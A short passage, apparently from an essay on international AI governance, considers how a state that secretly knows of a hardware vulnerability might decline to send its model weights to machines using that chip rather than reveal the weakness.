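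Secret knowledge of hardware attacks is harder to deal with. A state could demand a precaution, such as different memory modules, without explaining why, but the demand might reveal where the weakness is. A state that knows how to break a particular chip may prefer to say nothing and refuse to send its model weights to any machine that uses that chip.
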